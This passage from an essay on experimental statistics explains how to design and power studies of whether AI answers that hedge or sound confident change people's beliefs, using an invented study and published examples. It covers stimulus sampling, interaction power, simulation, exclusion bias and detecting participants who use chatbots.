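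The model should keep the random slope for the effect under test. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, repeats the rule that a test of an interaction needs a random slope for the interaction itself when all its factors vary within the unit. In the invented study, every person and every claim is paired with both hedged and plain answers, and with both correct and incorrect ones. The test of β₄ therefore needs a random slope for "hedged × wrong" for people and another for claims.

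As a rough check, the researcher can calculate the interaction separately for each of the 12 claims and run an ordinary t-test on the 12 numbers. If the mixed model gives a much smaller p-value than the t-test, it has probably left out a slope that matters.

### Why more participants can't make up for too few claims

Researchers routinely treat participants as a sample from a larger population and forget that their claims are a sample too. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) showed that ignoring this can seriously bias the results, and recommended mixed models as the remedy. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give standard errors for many designs. Adapted to three wordings, their formula for the difference between hedged and plain answers is

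Standard error = √(a² ÷ claims + b² ÷ people + 6σ² ÷ trials)

where a and b are the standard deviations of the hedging effect between claims and between people, and σ is the remaining noise. (With two wordings, the 6 would be a 4.) Recruiting more people shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first alone. If a is 6 points, 12 claims leave a standard error of at least 6 ÷ √12 = 1.7 points however many people take part, and 120 claims leave 0.55.

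With b also at 6 points, σ at 21, and 12 trials per person throughout, the standard errors are:

| Claims in the pool | 300 people | 3,000 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| 36 | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

With 300 people and 12 claims, the comparison between hedged and plain answers has a margin of error of 1.7 points, but only for those 12 claims. For similar claims in general, the margin is about 4 points. Increasing the number of claims from 12 to 120 reduces this wider margin far more than recruiting ten times as many people.

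*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* reports that studies of smaller effects may need more than 100 stimuli, and looks at ways to reduce the burden on participants by showing each of them only some. Wu and colleagues did this with pools of 120 claims per task, from which each person judged 12. A larger pool does mean more answers to write and check, since 120 claims in six versions require 720 answers, compared with 72 for 12 claims.

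Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with this whole approach because researchers almost never draw their stimuli at random, which makes it unclear what population the average describes. He would rather choose stimuli carefully so that any effect has the intended cause, and thinks five to ten can be more than enough in many situations. He also wants researchers to plot the effect for each stimulus.

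One of his examples is a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone's secret. It used 20 pairs of stories, and on average people were more willing to reveal intentional acts than unintentional ones. But the average doesn't show that only 11 of the 20 pairs had a clear effect individually, or that the largest effect may have had a different cause. That pair was about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables, and readers may have wanted to get him help rather than to expose him.

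In an experiment on AI answers, the same sort of plot could reveal a claim for which "I'm not sure" sounds absurd. With 300 people and 12 claims, about 100 people read each claim with a hedged answer and 100 with a plain one, so each claim's estimated effect has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 12 estimates would therefore have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points even if hedging had the same effect on every claim, and about 7 points if the true effects had a standard deviation of 6.

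Simonsohn is right that "claims in general" can only mean claims chosen by the same rules. But a company needs many claims, rather than a handful of well-chosen ones, to learn how much hedging changes influence on average. The plot is worth making in either case.

### Why interactions need so many people

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives its title from a simple experiment. Half of N people get a treatment and half don't, and each half divides equally into two types of people. The main effect compares two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error is

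√(σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2)) = 2σ ÷ √N

The interaction is the treatment's effect in one type minus its effect in the other. It involves four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)) = 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which takes sixteen times the sample. In general, the multiple is (2 × main effect ÷ interaction)².

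| Effect in type A | Effect in type B | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

The figure of sixteen therefore depends on the effects the researcher expects. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives sample sizes for 12 types of interaction, distinguished by shape. In the invented results, hedging takes 4 points off correct answers and 8 off incorrect ones. The main effect is the average, 6, and the interaction is the difference, 4, so the multiple is (2 × 6 ÷ 4)² = 9.

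A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half its size. If it does find a significant interaction in the right direction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

The observations in the invented study aren't independent, but the standard error from trial noise is still twice as large for the interaction as for the main effect. If hedging had the same effect for every person and claim, 80% power would require about 50 people for the main effect of hedging and about 450 for the interaction. The 300 people assumed so far would give 63% power for the interaction.

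### Simulating the study in advance

Formulas become unwieldy once people, claims and exclusions all matter. The alternative is to simulate the study. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes the basic recipe: generate random data many times, fit the model each time, and count how often the result is significant. For the invented study, the steps are:

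1. Choose the true effects, preferably the smallest that would matter in practice.
2. Choose how much people, claims and single trials vary, using pilot data.
3. Draw a new set of people and a new set of claims, and assign them to the real lists and orders.
4. Generate first and final ratings, keeping them between 0 and 100 so that people near the ends have little room to move.
5. Apply the planned exclusions, fit the planned model, and record the estimate of β₄ and its p-value.
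6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
7. Set β₄ to zero and run everything again. About 5% of the results should be significant, and a much higher figure means that the model is wrong.
8. Try other numbers of people and claims, and less favourable guesses in steps 1 and 2.

Drawing new claims in step 3 is essential because reusing the same ones would overstate the study's power. Running 1,000 repetitions instead of 100 reduces the margin of error around an estimated power of 80% from about 8 percentage points to about 2.5.

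A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that the 4-point interaction varies with a standard deviation of 6 points between people and between claims. The chance of detecting it is then:

| Claims in the pool | 300 people | 720 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| 60 | 54% | 82% | Over 99% |

With 12 claims, the study could never have an 80% chance of answering its main question, however many people it recruited. Judd and colleagues describe this ceiling, which depends on the size of the effect, the number of items and how much the items vary. A better plan is to write 60 claims and recruit 720 people, each of whom still judges 12. The claims can form five sets of 12, each with the same 36 schedules as before, giving 180 schedules with four people each.

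Wu and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, based on a pilot with 57 people. They replaced the pilot's effects with target values and tried samples of 100 to 500. At 300 people, power was above 80% for the main effects and for the interaction between detail and confidence. But they assumed an interaction as large as the effect of detail (0.6 in the units of their model for belief switches). If 300 people give 80% power for an interaction that large, the same sample gives only about 29% for one half the size. The lack of a significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that detail works equally well at every level of confidence.

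### Filtering on what people did after seeing the answers

Random assignment makes groups comparable when they see an answer. The answer may affect anything measured later, so choosing which people to analyse based on those measurements can make the groups no longer comparable.

Suppose an AI is always right, and 100 people read only hedged answers from it while another 100 read only plain ones. Forty people in the hedged group and 20 in the plain group ignore the AI, and everyone else moves 15 points toward its answers. The average movement is 9 points in the hedged group and 12 in the plain group, so hedging reduces the AI's influence by 3 points. To remove careless participants, the researcher then drops everyone whose final accuracy is below 50%. If those are the same people who ignored the AI, both averages become 15 and the effect of hedging disappears.

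Wu and colleagues excluded ten people for scoring under 50% on the fact-checking task. That could have caused this kind of bias if they scored the final answers rather than the first ones, but they don't say which they scored.

The count of ten people below 50% probably refers to final answers. Participants got 63.3% of the claims right at first. With 12 claims each, chance alone would put about 33 of the 314 remaining people below 50% on their first answers, and differences in knowledge would add more. Final answers were 80% correct, so chance alone would put about one person below 50%, and a few people who resisted the AI could easily make up the rest of the ten.

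Even so, removing these people distorted the results only slightly, because everyone in the study saw every framing and each removal took data from all six conditions equally. If the ten people had not moved at all, including them would have lowered the effect of medium confidence from 5.84 points to about 5.65. The same rule could seriously distort the results of a between-subjects study, or of one with a stricter cut-off.

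Dropping individual trials is riskier than dropping whole participants, even in a within-subjects design. Kim and colleagues' participants spent an average of 0.89 minutes on a bare incorrect answer and 1.39 minutes on one with sources. A rule that removed every trial shorter than 30 seconds would probably remove more trials with bare answers, and the remaining bare-answer trials would come from unusually careful readers.

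Controlling for a variable measured after participants read the AI's answer can cause the same bias as filtering on it. Wu and colleagues controlled for perceived agreement, which participants reported after reading the answer and which was associated with about 25 points less movement. If hedging made an extra 2% of participants think that the AI disagreed with them, this control would hide half a point of hedging's effect (25 × 0.02). The actual bias is probably smaller, since the rate of misreading differed by only about one percentage point between framings.

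The statistical model can instead include whether the side the AI actually took matched the participant's first answer, because this is fixed before the participant reads the AI's response. First ratings are safe to include for the same reason. On trial 9, for example, the first rating comes after eight AI answers but before the one whose wording the researcher is testing.

### What preregistration can and can't fix

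A preregistration for the invented study should name average belief shift as the main outcome and β₄ as the main test. It should also specify the model, the order in which to simplify it if the software can't fit it, the exclusion rules, and the sample size. Otherwise a researcher could try several random-effects structures and exclusion cut-offs, and keep the combination with the lowest p-value.

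Preregistering a flawed rule doesn't fix it, though. Wu and colleagues preregistered their 50% cut-off, but it probably still selected people based on something measured after exposure.

Stating predictions in advance helps readers tell them from surprises. Wu and colleagues predicted that higher confidence would lead to more belief change, but medium confidence had the largest effect, about 2.4 points more than high confidence. The standard error of that gap is roughly 1.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.04, and allowing effects to vary between people and claims would push it slightly above 0.05. There is strong evidence that hedged (low-confidence) answers move people less than neutral (medium-confidence) ones. The larger effect of neutral answers compared with emphatic (high-confidence) ones is an interesting lead that a new study should predict in advance.

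### Careless participants and participants who use AI

Attention checks are also measurements, so the AI's answers can affect the results of any check that comes after them. Kim and colleagues excluded 12 of 320 people, all after they had seen the AI's answers. Nine had failed an attention check after the task, three had finished in under five minutes, and one had written an off-topic comment (one person broke two rules). The timing hardly matters with so few exclusions and a within-subjects design, but a check before the first AI answer would have avoided the problem. Their recruitment rule did apply beforehand, admitting only people with at least 100 earlier tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more.

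In Wu and colleagues' attention check, the AI's response told participants which answer to select. The six people who failed may not have been paying attention, but a careful reader who distrusted the AI might also have refused to follow the instruction. This is less likely because participants knew that such trials would occur. Putting the instruction in the question would still be better, because following it would not depend on trusting the AI.

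Ordinary attention checks do little to catch participants who have a chatbot answer for them, because a chatbot can follow an instruction to choose a certain option more reliably than a tired person can. Experiments on AI answers are especially vulnerable because participants may ask a second AI about the first one's answer. Wu and colleagues told people not to use outside resources, but they also paid a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, which gave people a reason to look them up.

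Published results can sometimes be used to estimate the maximum share of participants who looked up the answers. When Kim and colleagues showed participants a bare incorrect answer, only 21.8% answered correctly, and when the incorrect answer came with an explanation, only 17.2% did. Someone who had looked up the question would normally have got it right, so at most about a fifth of participants can have done this, and probably far fewer, since some would have been right anyway. However, Kim and colleagues collected these data in August 2024, and looking things up with AI has become easier since.

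Wu and colleagues' data are less reassuring, because the average initial accuracy of 63.3% doesn't rule out that a fifth of their participants looked up every claim. The others would then have needed to get only 54% right at first. That is barely better than guessing, but it is plausible because the researchers deliberately avoided common knowledge.

The invented study could begin by testing for chatbot use with five obscure claims, shown without any AI answer, that people in a pilot study got right about half the time. Someone guessing has a one in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 22 of 720 honest guessers would do so. Far fewer would also put the slider within 10 points of the correct end every time. Because this test comes before the first AI answer, the researcher can exclude people who fail it without biasing the comparison between wordings. The test will miss anyone who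 turns to a chatbot only later, so the researcher should also remove the accuracy bonus.

Those who go undetected will usually shrink the effects. If 10% of the responses come from people or programs that ignore the wording, the 4-point interaction becomes 3.6, and detecting it takes roughly a quarter more data. But chatbots could also inflate the effects, because a chatbot that treats "I'm not sure" as evidence may react to the hedge more strongly than a person would. The study would then partly measure how one AI influences another.
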